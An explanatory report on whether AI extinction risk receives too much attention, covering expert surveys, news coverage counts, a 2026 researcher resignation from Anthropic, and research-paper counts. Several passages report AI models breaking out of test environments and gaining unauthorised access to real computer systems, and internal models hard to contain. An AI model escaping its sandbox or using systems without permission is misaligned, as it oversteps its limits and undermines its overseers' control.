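The 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't mean that researchers care little about extinction, just as nobody concludes from the 4.5% figure for bias that they care little about bias. Some related answers were also counted in other categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category, which is about the same as misinformation. But a person who worries about aligning AI with human values may be thinking of harms much smaller than extinction.

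In the same survey, the result changed greatly when researchers were given a list of options. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% chose misinformation and fake news when they could tick several possible harms, but only 8.8% named misinformation in answer to the open question. A low figure on the open question means that few people consider something the single biggest worry, though many more may consider it serious.

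A researcher could therefore belong to both the 5% and the 97%. For example, a researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century and is almost certain to fill the next election with fake videos. That researcher might well name misinformation as the biggest worry and still think a 5% chance of extinction is appalling. The AI Impacts survey had a similar result when respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

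The University College London survey does support the critics on one point. Most AI researchers don't worry almost exclusively about extinction, though the extinction statement alone might give that impression. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in 2023. Some were more worried about exaggeration than about extinction. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

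### Who answers

Most people who receive a survey ignore it, which matters if those who reply hold different views from those who don't. Even good public polls have this problem. In Pew's July survey, 85% of the invited panel members took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew adjusts its results to match the population on traits such as age, education and voting record, but it can't adjust for every trait that makes people willing to answer questions.

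AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the researchers it contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 5% finished it. They offered no incentive, and they acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical.

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the Stochastic Parrots statement, received an invitation to the AI Impacts survey but didn't respond. Mitchell told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that those who responded were probably more junior or keen to have their voices heard. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants might have given lower probabilities.

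Grace and colleagues tried to prevent some of the bias in who replied to their survey by paying participants and revealing little about the questions beforehand. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome. Only about 10% of participants had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a strong interest in the topic didn't dominate the sample. However, participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. If such people were also more likely to reply, the published figures are somewhat too high.

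Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts got its funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. One of the University College London researchers is Jack Stilgoe, the critic who warned of a smokescreen. Each team chose a type of question likely to produce the kind of result it found interesting. This doesn't justify discarding either survey, but it is a reason to read the questions before quoting the results.

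People also disagree about whether knowing more about AI safety makes someone a better judge of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. These experts might worry more if they knew the arguments. But the same pattern would appear even if the arguments were bad, because people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety, and people who find the arguments silly soon stop reading them.

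Selection bias is strongest in surveys of people who work on existential risk from AI. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a private summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the chance is negligible rarely choose to work on the problem, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them.

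Some of the 59 also distinguished sharply between the question's two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Reporting their answer as "a 25% chance of extinction" would be wrong.

The table compares these answers with those of some other groups. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. The last row gives answers from the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed before the talk at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts.

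| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

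Differences in wording explain part of this spread. Extinction alone must be less likely than extinction or disempowerment, and an event is less likely by 2100 than at any time in the future. But the safety leaders' median was five times as high as that of the researchers in 2023, even though only the leaders' question had a deadline, which should have lowered their estimates. Much of that gap must come from differences between the two groups, and some may come from advances in AI between the surveys.

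### Newer surveys

Estimates from 2022 to 2024 are old by the standards of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

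The panel also thinks a serious accident or attack is more likely than not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction than the experts were. These views are compatible, because someone can expect AI to cause a disaster on the scale of a plane crash and still think human extinction almost impossible.

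*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, in three rounds. They thought that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 85%:

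1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but these experts still seem considerably more worried than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which gave 62% for a period several times as long and counted much smaller events. People who rate risks one at a time may give each a modest-looking 10% without noticing the total.

Their list of the most severe harms includes concerns from both camps. Dangerous capabilities and weapons, which people in AI safety often discuss, appear alongside false information and the centralisation of power, which critics of extinction talk often raise.

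Researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison suggests a shift but doesn't establish its size.

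### From a disputed probability to proportionate attention

The safety leaders' estimate of 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even allowing for the difference between extinction and disempowerment, two people who agree that attention should match how likely a harm is and how bad it would be could set vastly different budgets, depending on which estimate they accept.

Jones's economic model, in which spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.33% within a decade or so, gives some idea of the effect. Suppose we spread each group's estimate evenly over the years until 2100:

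- The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade, so the model recommends spending nothing.
- The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, just enough to justify some spending.
- The safety leaders' 25% comes to more than 3% per decade, which would justify spending over a fifth of GDP a year.

Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time favors lower spending. The safety leaders' median date for AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs was 2033, and if the danger comes soon after that, most of the risk falls in the next couple of decades. But the calculation also treats disempowerment as if it killed everyone, which makes the safety leaders' budget too large.

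Even a single survey can be hard to summarize with one number. On the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If five researchers answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 24% and 50%, for example, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%.

The median describes a typical researcher. But someone who thought each of the five researchers was equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate an expected loss, which would more than triple the result compared with using the median. The objection to the mean is that a few people who hold extreme opinions, or who typed a large number without much thought, can raise it a lot. Campaigners who quote the mean of 16% and critics who quote the median of 5% may be describing the same answers.

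It is also not obvious which group to trust. Superforecasters and AI researchers both underestimated AI progress, and the safety leaders are a self-selected group. Nobody can check any of their estimates against a record of past extinctions.

AI researchers agreed much more about whether to do more work on the risks. In the 2023 survey, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. This is the most direct survey evidence for the claim that the field was neglected, but the question covered more than extinction. It defined safety research as any work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, and adding bias as an example made no difference to the answers.

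The same researchers were less sure that work on controlling advanced AI was urgent. Most thought it was at least a very important problem that such a system might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. But they didn't generally think working on this problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Fifty-five percent said people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many of them evidently thought both that the public worried for the wrong reasons and that society did too little about the risks.

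## News coverage, and the extinction warnings of September 2026

Critics who say that extinction gets too much attention often mean attention in the news media, which researchers can measure by counting articles. Counts for 2022 to 2024 don't suggest that the press was preoccupied with extinction. But they end almost two years before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic led to discussion of extinction on CNN, on BBC *Newsnight* and widely on social media.

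### Counting the articles

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the broadest of these counts, examined English-language news from 27 countries. The researchers began with 1.2 million online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained at least one of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, then tried to download them. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the downloads, leaving 42,853 articles.

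OpenAI's GPT-4o model then summarised every harm or risk in each article and put it into a category. Two of the researchers had decided on the categories by sorting 1,060 of these summaries by hand. In all, 16,312 articles mentioned at least one harm, and each could count in several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles mentioning a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
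| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, loss of biodiversity | 1.9% |

The 7.2% for existential risk is about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) each got nearly twice as much coverage. The existential category was also broad, since it included a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, which humanity might well survive.

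GPT-4o made a lot of mistakes, scoring only 0.60 out of 1 against the hand-sorted summaries on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the categories in which it caught at least 70% of the cases that people identified. Even if it missed 30% of the existential risks and never added one by mistake, the true share would be about 10%.

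They concluded that existential risk was a small but not entirely insignificant part of the coverage, and that the press had mostly covered more tangible dangers. This seems right for the articles they studied, but the sample leaves out most paywalled newspapers, everything in other languages and all of Latin America.

Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets. Some of the more striking regional figures are based on very few articles. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk, but that could be as few as three articles out of 13.

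The same three researchers looked at politics more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They analysed 12,385 articles that mentioned harms, drawn from news coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better this time, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a sample of 300 harms.

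The six-country study has no separate figure for existential risk, because one of its seven categories covers both takeover by AI and ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the highest shares among the six countries. Stories about AI escaping human control therefore made up at most a fifth of the American coverage, and probably much less.

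Within the category, right-biased American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones wrote about unreliable chatbots with safeguards that break easily. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but didn't count how often each kind of story appeared.

"Discrimination and toxicity" also meant different things in different outlets. It came up in 36.1% of articles from right-biased American outlets and 24.9% from left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets complained, for example, that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led police to wrongly arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A high figure for discrimination therefore doesn't necessarily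 mean that an outlet covered the harms that AI ethics researchers worry about.

YouGov found that concern about extinction rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed flat among conservatives. If coverage directly caused concern, it should have risen more among readers on the right than among readers on the left. However, the difference in coverage was only a couple of percentage points and may have changed since 2024.

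The two counts use the same database and cover the same 34 months, and many of the same articles probably appear in both, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for recurring themes in how the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. A reporter can make that comparison in an article about almost anything, such as a new product or a court case, so readers may come across the idea of extinction in articles that are mainly about something else.

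Magalhães and Smit thought that accusing journalists of hype was too simple. They found that journalists habitually treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology altogether. Those people gain little from an argument over whether extinction or bias deserves the front page.

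### Do journalists favour extinction?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has studied technology journalism for two decades, thinks the press has sensationalized the idea that AI could cause human extinction and shown little curiosity about the people who promote it. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted.

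Much of her evidence is about what people read:

- A writer at *The Guardian* said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.
- Ian Hogarth's essay about the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it came out.
- Microsoft's chief technology officer described a *New York Times* story about Bing's chatbot, which had tried to break up the reporter's marriage, as one of the most-read in the paper's history.

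The last of these was about a disturbing chatbot, not extinction. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The other 87% would include any headline about something else, such as students cheating with ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many were about extinction.

Her examples are good evidence that alarming articles find readers, but they don't show how many such articles there are. Weiss-Blatt quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the two counts, complaining of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He evidently saw no contradiction between this complaint and his own data, in which extinction was a minor topic.

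Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters leave out where the warnings come from. Many of the arguments developed in effective altruism and the overlapping rationality movement, which began on online forums such as LessWrong and tries to improve people's reasoning. Weiss-Blatt says that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI possible. She notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

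These are sensible questions, and reporters could also put them to companies that promise miracles. But knowing who paid for a warning doesn't tell a reader whether it is true. In the Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt says little about whether the warnings are true, except that the scenarios are "riddled with holes". She also thought that by the time she wrote, the mood had moved from treating AI as a threat to treating it as an opportunity, so even she didn't think extinction had dominated the news continuously since 2023.

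In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen replies to Weiss-Blatt by name. Writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Nielsen accepts that some journalism fits her description but thinks most of it errs in another way, by following the industry. When the institute's researchers studied British coverage in 2018, they linked nearly 60% of articles to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

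Canadian researchers similarly found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage was largely positive and mostly about economics.

Most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it is limited as evidence against a complaint about 2023. Nielsen acknowledges that early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger, which is closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes. Stories about extinction can also follow the industry's lead. The heads of the major AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, so journalists who reported it were covering an unusual kind of industry announcement.

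### How a small topic can fill the headlines

A count of articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone opens. Suppose seven of every 100 articles on AI's harms concern extinction, and each gets five times as many readers as each of the others. Those seven would then account for 27% of all reads (35 of every 128). *The Guardian*'s fivefold difference was between two particular articles, so the figure across the press may be quite different. But readers' impressions depend on what they read, and 7% of articles could easily make up a much larger share of that.

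Paywalls make the difference harder to measure. Hogarth's essay appeared in the *Financial Times*, which charges for most of its articles, so a researcher who can download only free articles will probably miss pieces like it.

The 27-country figure is also an average over 34 months, and extinction stories tend to come in bursts, set off by events such as an open letter or a book. If half of the articles mentioning existential risk had appeared in just two of those months, and the total number of articles about harms had been the same every month, existential risk would have featured in over 60% of the articles about harms in those two months and under 4% in the rest. This hypothetical pattern is probably too extreme, but the average doesn't rule out something like it in the spring of 2023.

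Repetition also makes a story easier to remember. When hundreds of scientists sign a one-sentence statement about extinction, most outlets report it on the same day, and a reader may see it five times. An investigation of biased hiring software often appears in only one newspaper, and the next investigation is about a different company's software. Biased software could therefore get more articles over a year than extinction and still be remembered less.

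### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. In a thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

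The announcement had over 115 million views by the following evening, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and over 150 million a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the figure at 169 million on 13 September. By paddo's count, that was 28 times as many views as when Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

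These figures are views, and one person can see a post several times. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, therefore probably overstated how many people the posts had reached overnight, which it put at more than 100 million.

Coxon's colleagues made the story harder to dismiss. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, so the public was hearing this from an employee whose job was to prevent the disaster. Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply by the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The reply had 40 million views of its own when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts.

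Other insiders expressed similar fears. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the fear was common among her peers and that nobody yet had a workable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival and insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers thought they were building something that could kill everyone. According to paddo, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building.

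On the night of 9 September, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of today's models than of an AI that makes itself more intelligent. On *Newsnight* the same day, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, found that the story had reached a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, which had never happened to her before. She thought it might be the first AI warning to truly reach the mainstream.

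Earlier warnings had come from more famous people, so Coxon's message alone doesn't explain its reach. Forlini suggests that the public was readier to hear it. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. People were also worried about jobs and data centres' electricity use. Forlini adds that Coxon sounded sure of himself and that Hubinger quickly backed him up.

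The incidents are the most convincing of these explanations. In Engagious's tests that summer, the story of OpenAI's model reaching Hugging Face seemed to persuade people who had been unmoved by executives' warnings. But each explanation would also fit if the post had caught on by chance, and there is no way to test whether it would have spread without the incidents.

Some headlines were more alarming than the statements they were based on. Zeteo ran one about nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the people it quoted, had written that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, though he saw several ways for AI to go badly. Coxon and Hubinger also referred to different periods. Coxon reported that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate of more than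 10% covered ten years. A reader who combined the two would get a more alarming forecast than either had made.

The story also fits Nielsen's description of news that depends on the industry for its sources. Coxon, Hubinger, Wang, Thomas, Turner and Wolfe all worked for AI companies or had until recently. This time the industry's staff were criticising their employers, and the companies hadn't organised the announcement, but people from outside the industry still had a small part in the story.

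### How far to trust Coxon

Coxon's critics questioned his experience, his motives and his evidence. Mills, who interviewed him the day after he resigned, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. His job was to make models more capable, which doesn't make him an authority on whether people can control them. But he had seen two of the leading companies from the inside, and as a pretraining researcher he was well placed to know how quickly the models were improving.

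Coxon had less of a financial conflict of interest than most. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months before that. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Accusing a company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise its share price, unless Marcus and others are right that talk of extinction attracts investors. In that case, Coxon would profit from his warning through his OpenAI shares, but he would have profited more by staying at Anthropic for another two months before giving it.

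The lack of evidence was a more serious problem. Forlini called the posts vague and expected them to cause more anxiety than change. Coxon didn't name a project that should stop, produce documents in which executives dismissed a danger, or propose a law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of any specific negligence.

Coxon's comments to Mills partly support this criticism. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify going faster. Anyone who took "neither company is acting responsibly" to mean he had witnessed safety violations at Anthropic would have been misled.

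But Coxon may have meant that it is irresponsible to race towards superintelligence without knowing how to control it, however carefully the staff follow their procedures. He wouldn't need leaked emails to support that, because everyone could already see that the companies were racing, and Hubinger had said publicly that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan.

Coxon's most newsworthy claim was about what his colleagues believed, and he was a good witness to that. Several of them confirmed it under their own names, at some risk to their careers. But he was no better placed than many other researchers to judge whether those beliefs were correct, and neither the number of views nor the number of colleagues who agreed helps much to settle that. Marcus and Ball were arguing about the right question, since they accepted that the warnings were sincere and still thought them wrong or harmful.

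Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no remedy also deserves some weight, because Johanna's experiment suggests that people are more willing to support regulation if they expect it to work. Still, at least one politician, Senator Bernie Sanders, promised legislation of his own the day after the posts.

### From September to December

On 24 November Axios, which had also published Mills's interview, published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

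Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

"Many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff, and someone can think a model is unsafe to release without expecting it to cause extinction. But this report was about how existing models had behaved in tests, so it was harder to criticize as vague than Coxon's posts.

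Journalists were still interested at the end of November. Reuters covered AI researchers' alarm about self-improving systems that month, and Marcus's prediction that AI would lead to deaths had made the news in October. But a few articles are poor evidence of how much coverage there was. Coverage of extinction could have fallen to a tenth of its September level, or it could have settled permanently above its level before Coxon resigned.

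Judging by view counts, the first burst of attention faded quickly. Coxon's announcement collected about 115 million views on its first day, about 35 million on the second and about 19 million over the next three days combined. Any single post fades like this, and people may have moved on to articles and interviews about it. Still, a decline in coverage over the autumn would be unsurprising, since Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts one and the midterm elections and the war with Iran were competing for space. Some fatigue had set in before the burst was over. Forlini's article, published two days after the resignation, began "Another day, another doomsday AI post".

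It is even harder to tell whether present harms lost coverage. The Associated Press report in *Fortune* could support either answer. It covered Coxon and also the models that had broken into real computer systems that summer, so a story about extinction also reported a present danger. But it did not mention bias, fraud or deepfakes, and we cannot tell from one article whether those subjects would have been given the space if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

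The three content analyses don't measure current coverage, because their most recent articles date from October 2024. That was before OpenAI's agents escaped a test, and almost two years before Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which got 40 million views. The 7.2% figure may still be roughly right for an ordinary month in late 2026, or extinction may now get several times as much coverage.

Researchers could test whether extinction coverage crowded out coverage of AI's present harms by applying the method of Allaham and colleagues to each week from June to December 2026. They would need both the number of articles on present harms and their share of the coverage. Suppose the press ran 100 articles a week on AI's harms in August, with 60 on present harms and seven on extinction, and 180 a week in September, with 66 on present harms and 80 on extinction. The share on present harms would fall from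 60% to 37%, which a critic could call crowding out, even though the press ran six more articles a week on harms such as bias and fraud.

If coverage of present harms did fall, the elections might be the cause. Comparing outlets would help, because the elections affected all of them but some gave Coxon far more space than others. If the fall was mostly at outlets that covered Coxon heavily, the warnings would be a likelier cause. A fall of the same size everywhere would suggest another cause. Broadcast transcripts, paywalled articles and readership figures for each article would also help.

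Original investigations would need a separate count, because a newspaper could print as many short items about deepfakes in October as in August while its only reporter with time to investigate a hiring program spent the autumn calling people at Anthropic.

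## Research papers, staff and money

People who call the risk of extinction neglected usually point to research, staff and money rather than news coverage. All three have grown quickly. Whether they are still small depends a lot on what counts as AI safety, because a broad definition can make the field look more than ten times as large as a narrow one.

### How many papers

The most commonly quoted figure is that about 2% of AI research is on safety. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, whose *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output quadrupled over those years, but the share stayed at about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

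ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work on getting AI systems to do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes aligning AI with human intentions and keeping it under control, as well as bias, fairness, explainability (showing why a system reached a decision) and robustness (coping with noisy, unfamiliar or malicious inputs). A paper on a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race would count.

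To apply the definition to so many articles, staff at Georgetown first labelled some by hand. They then wrote simple rules, such as looking for certain keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they identified an article as a safety article. They used these rules to label a much larger set, and ETO trained a model on that set to sort the rest. The model therefore learned from imperfect labels, and ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

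ETO found that algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent topics in safety research. People who quote the 2% to show how little research goes into preventing extinction are therefore counting a lot of research on present harms.

Semafor pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. That could be a reason to suspect ETO of making the field look neglected, but a narrow definition of the field would have made it look far more neglected.

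A newer count uses a narrower definition of AI safety but still yields a larger share. It covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, or general capabilities. Under this definition, a paper on biased hiring programs would not count as safety.

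| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2022 the share averaged 0.7%, well below ETO's 2% for about the same period, as expected with a narrower definition. The growth since then is too large to be explained by classifier error. But the count covers only three prestigious conferences, and safety may have grown less in the rest of AI research. It also omits workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

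Even the narrower definition includes work that has little to do with extinction. The largest topic is interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, which accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Another 298 are about adversarial robustness and 286 are about red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A company would want its chatbot to resist trick questions even if nobody worried about an AI takeover.

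The breakdown by topic allows a rough estimate of how many papers deal with losing control of AI. The most relevant topics are supervising systems that outperform people, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deception, control, the theory of agents, and deliberately misaligned test models. Together they account for 347 papers, or 15% of the total. Adding the 457 papers on training models to be aligned brings this to 35%. If the mix was the same in 2026, then

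8.3% × 0.15 ≈ 1.2%

8.3% × 0.35 ≈ 2.9%

Perhaps 1–3% of the papers at these conferences dealt fairly directly with keeping advanced AI under control. The 1% figure is probably too low for 2026, because research on deception and monitoring has grown from almost nothing. The 3% figure includes papers on making today's chatbots more helpful or polite.

### Safety papers and ethics papers

To judge whether extinction gets too much research compared with present harms, we need to count both in the same way. Roytburg and Miller come closest to doing this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches.

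| Type of paper | Number | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |

The two fields are almost exactly the same size on this count. The choice of conferences favours ethics, because two of the 12 specialise in ethics and only one in security and trustworthiness. But the safety papers include work on robustness and other topics that have little to do with extinction. If only a third of the safety papers were about controlling advanced AI, as the breakdown for the three big conferences suggests, ethics papers would outnumber those by about three to one.

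These figures make it unlikely that extinction has taken over AI research. Competition from safety could still have slowed the growth of ethics research, but ethics is not the smaller field.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied how separate AI safety and AI ethics are as fields. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were counted as having worked on both. One paper containing terms from both the safety and ethics lists was enough to be counted, so many of these authors may have little interest in one of the subjects. Still, researchers who can write about both don't fit the idea that the two fields are rivals for funding.

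### What the companies publish

The critics have a stronger case about research by AI companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' as research on safety and reliability, adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked there.

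Most of the companies' safety work focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with risks that Strauss and colleagues consider most serious once people are using the products, such as misinformation, persuasion, and mistakes in medicine and finance. The companies had published about eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Neither group had any on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

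The 4% figure is probably too low. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. For medicine they used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so they would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. The figure also leaves out most research on bias, which they put in a separate category.

They blame commercial incentives and the influence of existential-risk thinking for the gap. Commercial incentives are the more convincing explanation, since a company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product is addictive. If concern about extinction were the main cause, universities should have done much better than companies, but they managed only 6%. Universities also lack data on how people use the products, because the companies don't share it.

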